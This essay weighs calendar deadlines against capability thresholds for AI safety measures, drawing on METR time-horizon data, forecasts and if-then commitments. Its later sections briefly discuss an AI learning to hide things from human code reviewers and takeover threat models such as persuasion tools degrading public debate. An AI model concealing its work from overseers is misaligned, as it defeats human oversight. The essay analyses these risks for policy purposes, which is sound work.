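# Capability thresholds or calendar deadlines: deciding when AI safety measures must be in place

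## What it means to time safety measures by capability or by date

Safety measures for advanced AI, from locks on a data centre to agreements between governments, have to be working before the dangers they guard against arrive. A legislature, a regulator or a company writing its own policy has to state when a measure must be in place. A *calendar deadline* requires the measure to be in place by a stated date, whatever AI systems can do by then. A *capability-stage criterion* requires it to be in place before, or as soon as, AI systems reach a stated level of capability. The two requirements take effect at different times if AI progresses faster or slower than the writer expected, even if they looked interchangeable when written.

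A regulator might, for example, want AI laboratories to protect their models' weights well enough to hold off a foreign intelligence service. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. They can also undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, as Holden Karnofsky pointed out in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs. The regulator could tie the requirement to a date, such as "by 1 January 2028", or to a capability, such as "before a model can do most of a laboratory's research".

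With a calendar deadline, a laboratory's head of security knows how much time there is and can plan a budget and hiring, and an auditor can check the measures on 2 January. But neither knows how capable the laboratory's models will be by then. The latest model might be only a useful assistant, in which case the laboratory has bought expensive protection somewhat early. Or it might be the successor to a model that took over most of the research in the spring of 2027 and was stolen then, in which case the protection came too late.

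A capability threshold makes clear what a safety measure is for, but not when it must be in place. Even the recent pace of progress is hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent August to October 2026 reviewing internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own development. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. But if the 80% estimate is roughly right, research speeds up as models get closer to doing most of it, and the regulator's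 capability threshold will tend to be reached sooner than a steady trend would suggest.

### Windows, thresholds and triggers

Weight security is one part of a *safety architecture*, all the technical and institutional measures that keep AI risk low. The other parts are safeguards on use (training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs), oversight of AI systems while they work, bodies that test models, and laws and agreements. A measure's *lead time* is the time from the decision to build it until it works. Lead times differ, so it makes little sense to give all these measures one date or one capability level. A developer can add a filter far more quickly than it can rebuild its security, and either is likely to be quicker than negotiating a treaty.

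Each measure also has a *window*, which opens when someone can first usefully build it and closes when it is too late. For weight security, the window closes when a model dangerous enough to matter exists on servers that a capable thief can reach, because nobody can recall stolen weights. The opening is easier to see for oversight. Researchers can sketch methods for supervising an AI system that runs experiments for weeks, but they can't test those methods properly until something like that system exists.

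The start and end of the window for putting safety measures in place depend on what AI systems can do, which is the basic case for tying requirements to capability. The basic case for dates is that the work within that window takes months or years regardless of what the models can do.

Two capability levels determine when work on a safety measure must start and when the measure must be ready. The *capability threshold* is the level at which the measure must already be working. In the regulator's wording, this is the ability to do most of a laboratory's research. The *start trigger* is a lower level, at which work must begin for the measure to be ready at the threshold. The time between reaching the trigger and reaching the threshold must be at least as long as the measure's lead time. If a requirement sets a threshold but no start trigger, a developer can remain formally in compliance while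 delaying work until it is too late to finish the measure in time.

### The if-then commitment

A capability-stage criterion usually takes the form of an *if-then commitment*, which Karnofsky's paper sets out at length (he credits another paper with the term). Under this commitment, if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary until they are.

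Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The capability, which he calls a tripwire, is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He suggests that this person probably has a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10%. Once a model can do this, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even keep it.

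The promise to delay makes an if-then commitment a rule about timing. A calendar deadline requires developers to finish the safety work by a set date, whereas an if-then commitment requires them to hold the model back until the work is done. In principle, then, an if-then commitment doesn't require anyone to know beforehand when the capability will arrive.

Karnofsky argues that this has a political advantage, because people who expect the weapons-adviser capability very soon can accept the same commitment as people who expect it in the distant future or never. The first group will expect serious mitigations soon, while the second will expect to pay for little beyond running the tests. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had made the same case to people who want a moratorium on AI development and people who think it too early to worry, provided that the evaluations are accurate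 enough to tell the two situations apart.

People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can sign the same commitment, but they will still disagree about when to start preparing to keep it. If weight security takes three years to build, funding has to start three years before the threshold is reached, so a person who expects the threshold in 2028 and a person who expects it in 2045 will disagree about this year's budget. In Karnofsky's account of how a company would use a commitment, the company forecasts that it will have models with the tripwire capability "in N years" and staffs its teams accordingly, which requires a calendar estimate. A start trigger narrows the disagreement because it also depends on capability, but someone still has to estimate how long it will take to get from the trigger to the threshold.

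Karnofsky concedes that the framework has other limits. Tests will probably never fully rule out that a model has a tripwire capability, so people who think the danger is huge and imminent may find the framework too lax. It also works poorly for some risks, especially those that build up over many small incidents with no single point at which to stop.

Early proposals for AI safety standards paired a triggering condition with obligations. For instance, a developer whose system could replicate itself without human help would have to pay for security audits before deploying it. The condition could be a direct test of the capability or a proxy for it, such as the amount of computation used in training (a *compute threshold*). In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, developed this approach into the responsible scaling policy, a document in which a developer states what level of capability it can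 handle safely with its current protections and when it would stop. METR wanted such a policy to cover the capability limits, the protections, the evaluations, the response if protections lag behind, and a way to hold the developer to all of it. It credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content. In one of METR's examples, which is close to the regulator's second wording, if AI could increase the risk from bioweapons, security against weight theft has to be in place before it is safe to build the model.

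Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023, according to AISafety.info. These policies are now generally called *frontier safety frameworks*. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to write one, four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. Eleven of the twelve covered weight security and nine contained capability thresholds, but only eight gave conditions for halting development. The omission in the other four matters for weight security because a thief can steal a model before its developer releases it.

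The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks, but calls their effectiveness uncertain, partly because no standardised external audits exist. The companies also keep revising their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its own in 2026.

### Time horizon and doubling time

Comparing a date with a capability level requires a measure of how capability rises over time. The best known is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

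METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent has an estimated 50% chance of success. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a large set of tasks. For most tasks, it defines the length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to estimate how the agent's chance of success varies with task length.

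So a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

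By May 2026 the best models had reached the end of this scale, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and added much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That figure is third-hand and deserves some caution, but it fits the earlier trend.

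The *doubling time* is how long the horizon takes to double. METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days for its full series, which begins in 2019. This is usually quoted as about seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. For models since 2023 METR got 130.8 days, a little over four months, and for models since 2024 it got 89 days, about three months. These estimates use the same method and overlapping data, and differ mainly in the start date of the trend. Better statistics will not settle which period to project forward. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this reading. In that reanalysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling times by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

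If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Applying this to the regulator's two wordings requires a starting point and a threshold. The starting point used here is 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The threshold is 2,000 hours, about a working year, chosen to stand for "most of a laboratory's research". Nobody has shown that the two are equivalent, but the calculation needs a number.

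| Doubling time | Horizon on 1 January 2028 | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 1,600 hours | end of January 2028 |
| 4 months | about 640 hours | July 2028 |
| 7 months | about 195 hours | December 2029 |

The middle column shows the uncertainty under the calendar deadline, when the best model could have a horizon of five working weeks or forty. The right-hand column shows the uncertainty under the capability wording, where the date the measures are due varies by nearly two years. The deadline of 1 January 2028 falls only a month before the measures are needed on the three-month reading, and 23 months before on the seven-month reading.

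The time horizon is one of several measures of capability, and the others give quite different results for research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October 2026, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Despite this fast improvement, agents reach a 50% success rate on tasks of about three hours at best, compared with a working week on METR's scale. The gap is between three and four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling.

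Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data of this kind prove METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. He adds that the gap is widening, since at an 80% success rate OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence that the trend is wrong. The gap itself is harder to dismiss, and METR's own newer tests support it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a job that depends on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful.

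The word "most" creates the difficulty for the regulator. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A laboratory that counted every task equally could report the threshold as crossed well before one that weighted tasks by importance.

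## When a fixed year misleads and when it serves

Anyone who proposes a date for a safety measure is betting that the capability it guards against will not arrive sooner. A forecast that gives the probability of that capability arriving in each year can be used to calculate the chance that it arrives before the proposed date, which is the chance that the measure comes too late.

In *My AI Opinions*, the essayist Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. By his estimates, if a regulator requires laboratories to secure their model weights by 1 January 2028, there is about a one in four chance that AGI comes first. The risk that the deadline is too late is probably higher, because stolen weights are likely to become dangerous well before AI reaches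 that level.

If the regulator had chosen the end of 2034, the median forecast, the measure would have a 50% chance of being late. The median is still a tempting choice because forecasters put it in their headlines and it looks neutral.

Whether even odds are acceptable depends on the costs. Let $T$ be the unknown date on which the capability arrives, $D$ the deadline, and $F(D)$ the probability that $T$ falls before $D$. Suppose each year that the measure stands ready before anyone needs it costs $c$, and each year that it is missing after that point costs $k$. The expected cost of the deadline is

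$$C(D) = c\,E[\max(T-D,\,0)] + k\,E[\max(D-T,\,0)]$$

Moving the deadline slightly later saves $c$ in the cases where the capability has not yet arrived, which have probability $1-F(D)$. It costs $k$ in the cases where it has, which have probability $F(D)$. The best deadline is where the two balance:

$$F(D^*) = \frac{c}{c+k}$$

The median forecast date is the right deadline only if being a year late is exactly as bad as being a year early. If being late is nine times as bad, the deadline should be the date by which the forecast gives a 10% chance that the capability has arrived, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance. Even these deadlines are too lenient for securing model weights, since a thief needs only one day of inadequate protection.

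Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, illustrate what the 10% point means in years. About 1,900 people have forecast there when the "first general AI system" will appear, meaning a system that can, among other things, pass a long Turing test and put together a model car. In late October 2026 the median forecast was 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival before 26 March 2028 and a 25% chance after October 2036. A lognormal curve, often used for waiting times with a long tail, fits those three points closely and puts the 10% point in June 2027. A regulator who wanted only a 10% risk of being late would therefore have had to give laboratories less than eight months' notice. If weight security takes three years to build, no laboratory starting from nothing could have met that deadline. There would also have been a 50% chance that the measure was in place more than three years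 before it was needed.

### How far the forecasts differ, and how far they have moved

This test is only as good as the forecast, and during 2026 some prominent forecasts moved by years. The best documented are those of the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It forecasts several milestones, which are easy to mix up:

- An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
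- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* has arrived when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human ones working without AI.
- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

For the regulator's threshold, "most of a laboratory's research", the Superhuman AI Researcher is the closest match, though it is somewhat more demanding.

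In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both changes came within about three months of the previous forecast. The forecast moved partly because METR's time horizon had been doubling faster than the group had assumed. Another reason was that Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need (at an 80% success rate) from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

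By August the forecasts seemed to have settled. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly. They had added two new ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue, and were encouraged that both agreed with the estimate from time horizons. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, thought the model's probabilities for the arrival of the Automated Coder were too confident. He lowered them from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. Even with his lower figures, a safety measure that must be in place before the Automated Coder arrives would have a 60% chance of being late if its deadline were January 2030.

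Then on 5 November METR published its review of Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with its estimate that the company was progressing at about twice its earlier rate. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced that all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would come before 2029. Lifland's own median had been about 2030, as Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports. (Zvi Mowshowitz writes a newsletter on AI.)

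The size of this surprise matters more for setting dates than the new median does. Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. This may have been an unlikely event, but the forecast may also have been too narrow. If it was too narrow, a regulator who relied on its 10% point would have been running a risk greater than 10%. Other researchers had not expected so large a speed-up either. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

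Outsiders missed the acceleration partly because the evidence was inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models behind it were unreleased and finished training between July and October. As Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump in the spring. A regulator who sets a date from public benchmarks is using figures that are several months old, and a lag that long now matters.

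There are good reasons not to move all the way to 2027 either. The November revision rests mostly on one report about one company, and that report stresses how uncertain its findings are. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their methods also give different dates. The model's median is February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's figure for November, while extrapolating from what employees say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people are treating a real possibility as the baseline.

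Forecasts on Metaculus have moved both earlier and later. The site's oldest question on the subject, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), sets a fairly low bar. A single system must pass a simple Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of understanding pronouns, and learn an old Atari game. The table gives the median forecast at four dates, with the middle half of the probability in brackets.

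| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | October 2027 (December 2025 to March 2032) | July 2032 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | no figure |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

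The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved six months earlier, then fourteen months later, then nearly ten months earlier. A legislature that took its date from the June 2026 forecast would have chosen a year that the same forecasters had abandoned by October. In the October forecast, a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI fell before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Either some forecasters thought a qualifying system might already exist, or they had not updated their forecasts recently. Both explanations are reasons to be wary of copying the number into a regulation.

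A median can also come with a condition that changes how to read it. Suppose a panel of experts gives a 70% chance that the capability arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival year of 2045. A measure due in 2045 would then have a 35% chance (0.7 × 0.5) of being late, and the unconditional median would be later than 2045.

Definitions explain only some of the spread between forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and Todd includes his own forecasts among the failures. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Eighteen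 months is a short record, and forecasting errors can change direction, as the Metaculus figures suggest. Still, this record is a reason to doubt a deadline supported only by a late median forecast. Some company leaders are still moving their forecasts earlier. In November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

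For the regulator's date of 1 January 2028, the forecasts give these chances that the capability comes first:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Chance before 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | more than 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65%, depending on the author |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | a little under 50% |
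| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | about 25% |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | general AI | about 20%, from the fitted curve |

A regulator who can tolerate at most a 10% risk should reject the date on every row. The test is therefore useful for settling some questions even while forecasters disagree, but it can't produce a date that everyone would accept as safe.

Cautious dates also have the advantage of moving less. Fitting the same kind of curve to Metaculus's June 2026 forecast for general AI puts the 10% point in October 2027. By October 2026, that point had moved four months earlier, to June 2027, while the median had moved by 27 months. The 10% point has little room to move because it is already close to the present, but a deadline that close is also the hardest to meet.

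### What goes wrong with a named year

The obvious danger of a fixed year is that it may come too late. In an online exchange about if-then commitments, one advocate of slowing AI down wrote that the ideal time to halt would be at roughly the capability levels expected in early 2027. Two years earlier, the writer would have predicted that those levels were more than three years away. Because the proposal tied the halt to capability, the wrong forecast did not undermine it, whereas a proposal to "halt in 2028" would have needed rewriting. The comment also shows that choosing the right stage achieves little by itself. The writer saw no prospect of coordinating a global pause within the next year, and so had fallen back on stopping as soon as possible.

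A date that turns out to be too early does a different kind of damage, because people remember it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered that year the single most likely one, but their medians were somewhat later because the forecast had a long tail of late dates. The title includes only the most likely year. In November 2025 the group added a note to the page "to prevent misunderstandings", stating that nobody knew exactly when AGI would come. Alexander's own even-odds year is 2034.

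Anyone who judged the scenario by the date in its title would have found the past year confusing. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's, and in August it estimated 70% to 90%. By November it thought that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. A politician who told voters in spring that the warning was wrong because it was running late would have had to take it up again in autumn.

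Climate researchers and campaigners have already had this argument. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C, and campaigners and journalists turned one of its emission pathways into the claim that the world had twelve years left. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues objected in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), a comment in *Nature Climate Change*. They argued that the deadline was political rhetoric and that the panel should openly challenge it. They warned that if 2030 came with no visible catastrophe, people might decide that the scientists had raised a false alarm. Meanwhile, politicians and others could use talk of an emergency to push through drastic measures that deserved a longer debate.

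This critique's point about crying wolf applies fully to AI, but its objection to false cutoffs applies only in part. Climate damage grows with every tonne of carbon dioxide, so there is no day on which action becomes pointless, and a deadline wrongly implies that there is one. Some AI measures do have a real cutoff. For example, security for model weights fails at its main purpose if it arrives a week after the weights are stolen. The problem with an AI deadline is that it sets a date for that cutoff when nobody has grounds to be sure the date is right.

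It helps to work out what a quiet year would actually tell us. Suppose that Alexander's forecast is right and that 2027 ends without AGI. The chance of AGI by 2034 was 50%, and half of that lay in the period that has now passed. The new chance is

$$\frac{0.50-0.25}{1-0.25} \approx 33\%$$

and the chance by 2045 falls from 75% to about 67%. A quiet 2027 is therefore good news, and a reason to think that the capability is somewhat further off. It is a long way from a reason to cancel the measure. The opposite mistake is just as easy: if the date passes and the measure isn't ready, people who believed in the deadline may conclude that it is now too late to bother, even though the capability has not arrived and the window is still open.

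Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it counts on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. A date alone has the second flaw almost by definition, because it includes no instructions for what to do once it has passed.

A fixed deadline can also encourage delay. A security team with a deadline of January 2028 and a full workload in 2026 will be inclined to leave the job until 2027, and its managers can justify the wait by pointing to the deadline. The latest acceptable date then becomes the planned one. If the capability arrives six months early, the team may have barely begun the work.

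### Where dates do better

Still, an auditor can tell whether a fixed deadline has arrived without testing any system's capabilities. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how fast Anthropic was progressing, and its estimate still covered a wide range. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Any developer well ahead of its competitors has the same motive, so the evidence for a capability trigger will tend to be most secret at the laboratory where the trigger matters most.

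Dates also let many organisations act together. Laboratories reach a capability threshold, or claim to, at different times, but a fixed date is the same for all of them. Ministries and companies budget by the year, so a fixed date is easier to plan for. The requirement also applies without any laboratory having to declare its models dangerous.

How well a fixed deadline works depends on what is due, as the Seoul commitments show. The companies that signed in May 2024 agreed to publish their frontier safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Ten months after that date, by METR's count, 12 of the 20 eventual signatories had published one. More than eight may have missed the deadline, since METR's list doesn't show who was on time. Even so, twelve is a respectable result for a voluntary promise with no penalty, given that only a handful of companies had anything of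 the kind at the start of 2024.

The date did much less to ensure that the documents contained what they were supposed to. Under the Seoul text, the frameworks were supposed to set thresholds at which risk becomes intolerable, but three of the twelve, those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, have no capability thresholds. Cohere's concentrates on harms such as malware and child sexual exploitation material. Anyone can check whether a company has published a document by a given day, but judging whether the document would restrain the company takes a close reading, and readers may disagree. A deadline works better when compliance is easy to verify, and companies that want to comply with little effort will notice which parts are hard to check.

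The strongest case for dates comes from cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, and nobody knows when one will exist. A spy agency that built one first would have every reason to keep quiet, so a rule of the form "replace the encryption before such a machine exists" would be impossible to apply. The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Let $x$ be the number of years for which data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years it takes to move to new encryption, and $z$ the number of years until the machine exists. Trouble follows if

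$$x + y > z$$

because an eavesdropper can record the traffic now and decrypt it later. A hospital whose records must stay private for ten years, and which needs eight years to replace its systems, is safe only if the machine is more than 18 years away. The inequality doesn't reveal $z$. It does show how confident an organisation must be about $z$ before it can justify waiting, and for many organisations that is more confidence than anyone has.

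Governments therefore chose dates without waiting for the forecasters to agree. In a November 2024 draft, the US standards agency NIST proposed discouraging the most common strengths of the old cryptographic methods after 2030 and forbidding those methods at any strength after 2035. A fixed date suits this problem because the replacement is worth having whenever quantum computers become able to break the old methods, the standards for it already exist, and thousands of suppliers have to switch together to keep their products compatible.

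The threat may be arriving earlier than the schedule assumed. In early December 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #197* noted a joint statement on recent cryptographic advances from the White House cyber office, the NSA and CISA. Eight companies, including Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to the new encryption. Mowshowitz was waiting for the situation to become clearer before explaining it in full, and it would be rash to guess at the cause. But the episode shows that when the forecast behind a date fails, the date's usefulness depends on how organisations responded to it. The 2035 date helped those that began migrating when the dates came out, because they can now speed up work already under way. It may have harmed those that took it as permission to wait until 2033, because they have not yet started.

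Only some AI safety measures closely resemble this case. Weight security does, because it is useful at any level of capability and engineers broadly know how to improve it. Methods for supervising an AI that runs experiments for weeks fit less well. Researchers can't yet specify what the finished methods would be, so setting a date for them mostly expresses a hope that they will be ready.

OpenAI made a promise of that second kind in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of getting AI systems much smarter than humans to follow human intent. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. In May 2024, ten months into the four years, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team.

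The year was not badly chosen. Four years from July 2023 is July 2027, the middle of the year in which Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher. A team that had kept to the schedule might have finished just in time, or slightly late. But nobody outside OpenAI could hold the company to the date, and there was no stated consequence if the work stopped. OpenAI still has a dated research goal, but for capability. The Indian Express reports that the company claims strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Laboratories that publish such targets give regulators the developer's own plan, which is better than an outside forecast. A requirement for 1 January 2028 would come only two months before OpenAI's target, and that margin would shrink or disappear if the company finished early. Anthropic has also set dated safety goals, which are better discussed with the other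 promises that companies made.

A date set by campaigners carries less commitment than any of these. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 with Nobel laureates and former heads of state among its supporters, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Fifteen months is very little time to negotiate a treaty, though enough for a political declaration if the main powers want one. The date gave diplomats and journalists something definite to ask about, but the governments that would have to meet it had neither set nor accepted it, whereas the Seoul companies had agreed to theirs. On 10 November 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, Lifland and colleagues were still calling for an international agreement on AI development.

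If the year ends without an agreement on red lines, that will be evidence about the state of diplomacy, but not about how close AI systems are to crossing those lines. Instead of naming another year, the organisers would do better to specify what an AI system must not yet be able to do when the agreement takes effect, and to set a deadline for the negotiations, which are the part of the work that governments control.

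## Deciding which stage of AI capability closes the window

Anyone who ties a safety measure to a stage of AI capability has to identify the last stage at which the measure would still be in time. They also need to know the first stage at which work on it is worthwhile, because a requirement that applies much earlier may call for something nobody yet knows how to build.

A window can open because engineers get something to test the measure on, as with oversight of AI agents. It can also open because AI systems become good enough to do part of the building, so that a team can finish a three-year job in six months. A window can close because it is too late to install the measure, as when a thief already has the weights. It can also close because a measure already in place is no longer enough, as when people still review an AI's code but the AI has learned to hide things from them.

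Nothing guarantees that a window opens before it closes. If the only system on which researchers could test a method is already dangerous enough to need it, there is no time to build the method unless the developer stops at that level for a while. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this capability restraint and treats it as a separate factor from progress in safety techniques and from evaluating risks. (He works at Anthropic but writes there for himself.)

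### What to do before the window opens

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) whether an hour of work against a distant catastrophe is worth more now or later. The case for waiting is that people see distant dangers poorly, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that the real danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

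Other kinds of work gain from an early start. A change of direction helps more the sooner it happens, and training is useful in all the years that follow it. An hour of recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of other people's work. Some jobs have stages that must be done in order, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord called this serial depth. He was least sure of this reason for starting early, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

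His advice was to build up general resources such as money, skills and political influence, and to leave most direct work on particular dangers for later. When he wrote, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which left about 25 years. If only a year or two is left, as the forecasts of November 2026 suggest, the same reasoning supports nearly the opposite advice. Researchers can now see the danger much better, and slow investments no longer have time to pay off, since money that doubles in 25 years grows by less than 6% in two.

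Ord's distinction is still useful for dividing the work on a single measure. A testing body can hire and train inspectors before anyone knows which model they will inspect, but it can't sensibly finish a test for a new kind of AI agent until it has such an agent to try it on.

Some direct work may also take much less effort if it waits until AI can help. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, restates his view that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue, for example, that if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today helps patients only until that AI arrives.

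Waiting for AI help is a riskier bet for safety measures. The AI has to be good enough to help, yet still weak or trustworthy enough for people to rely on what it produces. Developers also have to use its labour for safety while competitors use theirs to build better models. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours noted, in its introduction to an interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra recorded in October 2025, that AI companies describe switching AI labour to safety as their strategy, but that none had committed to switching a particular fraction of it. One of Carlsmith's critics also sees no reason to expect AI to speed up safety work as much as work on capabilities. A regulator counting on AI help should at least get companies to commit to a fraction in writing.

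### The point of no return

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines the *point of no return* as the day on which people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. This might happen years before any AI system is in control of anything. He gives three examples:

- A superhuman system is still safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will finish their own before anyone can convince them of the danger.
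- Weaker systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing them down has become politically impossible.
- AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously.

A threshold set at superhuman AI might just catch the first case, but it would miss the other two.

The window for securing a model's weights closes when they are stolen, even if the model isn't dangerous yet, because whoever holds the weights can keep improving it. The threshold for weight security should therefore be the capability level from which a thief could make the model dangerous, which is lower than the level at which it is already dangerous. How much lower depends on the thief's skill and computing power, and on how much the model can help with the work.

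One critic objected that a point of no return depends on what people are able to do, just as a weak net has to catch a falling ball sooner than a strong one does. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and his definition refers to a particular group and its current influence. The objection is a good reason to look for the point at which it becomes too late for each measure, instead of a single level at which everything is lost.

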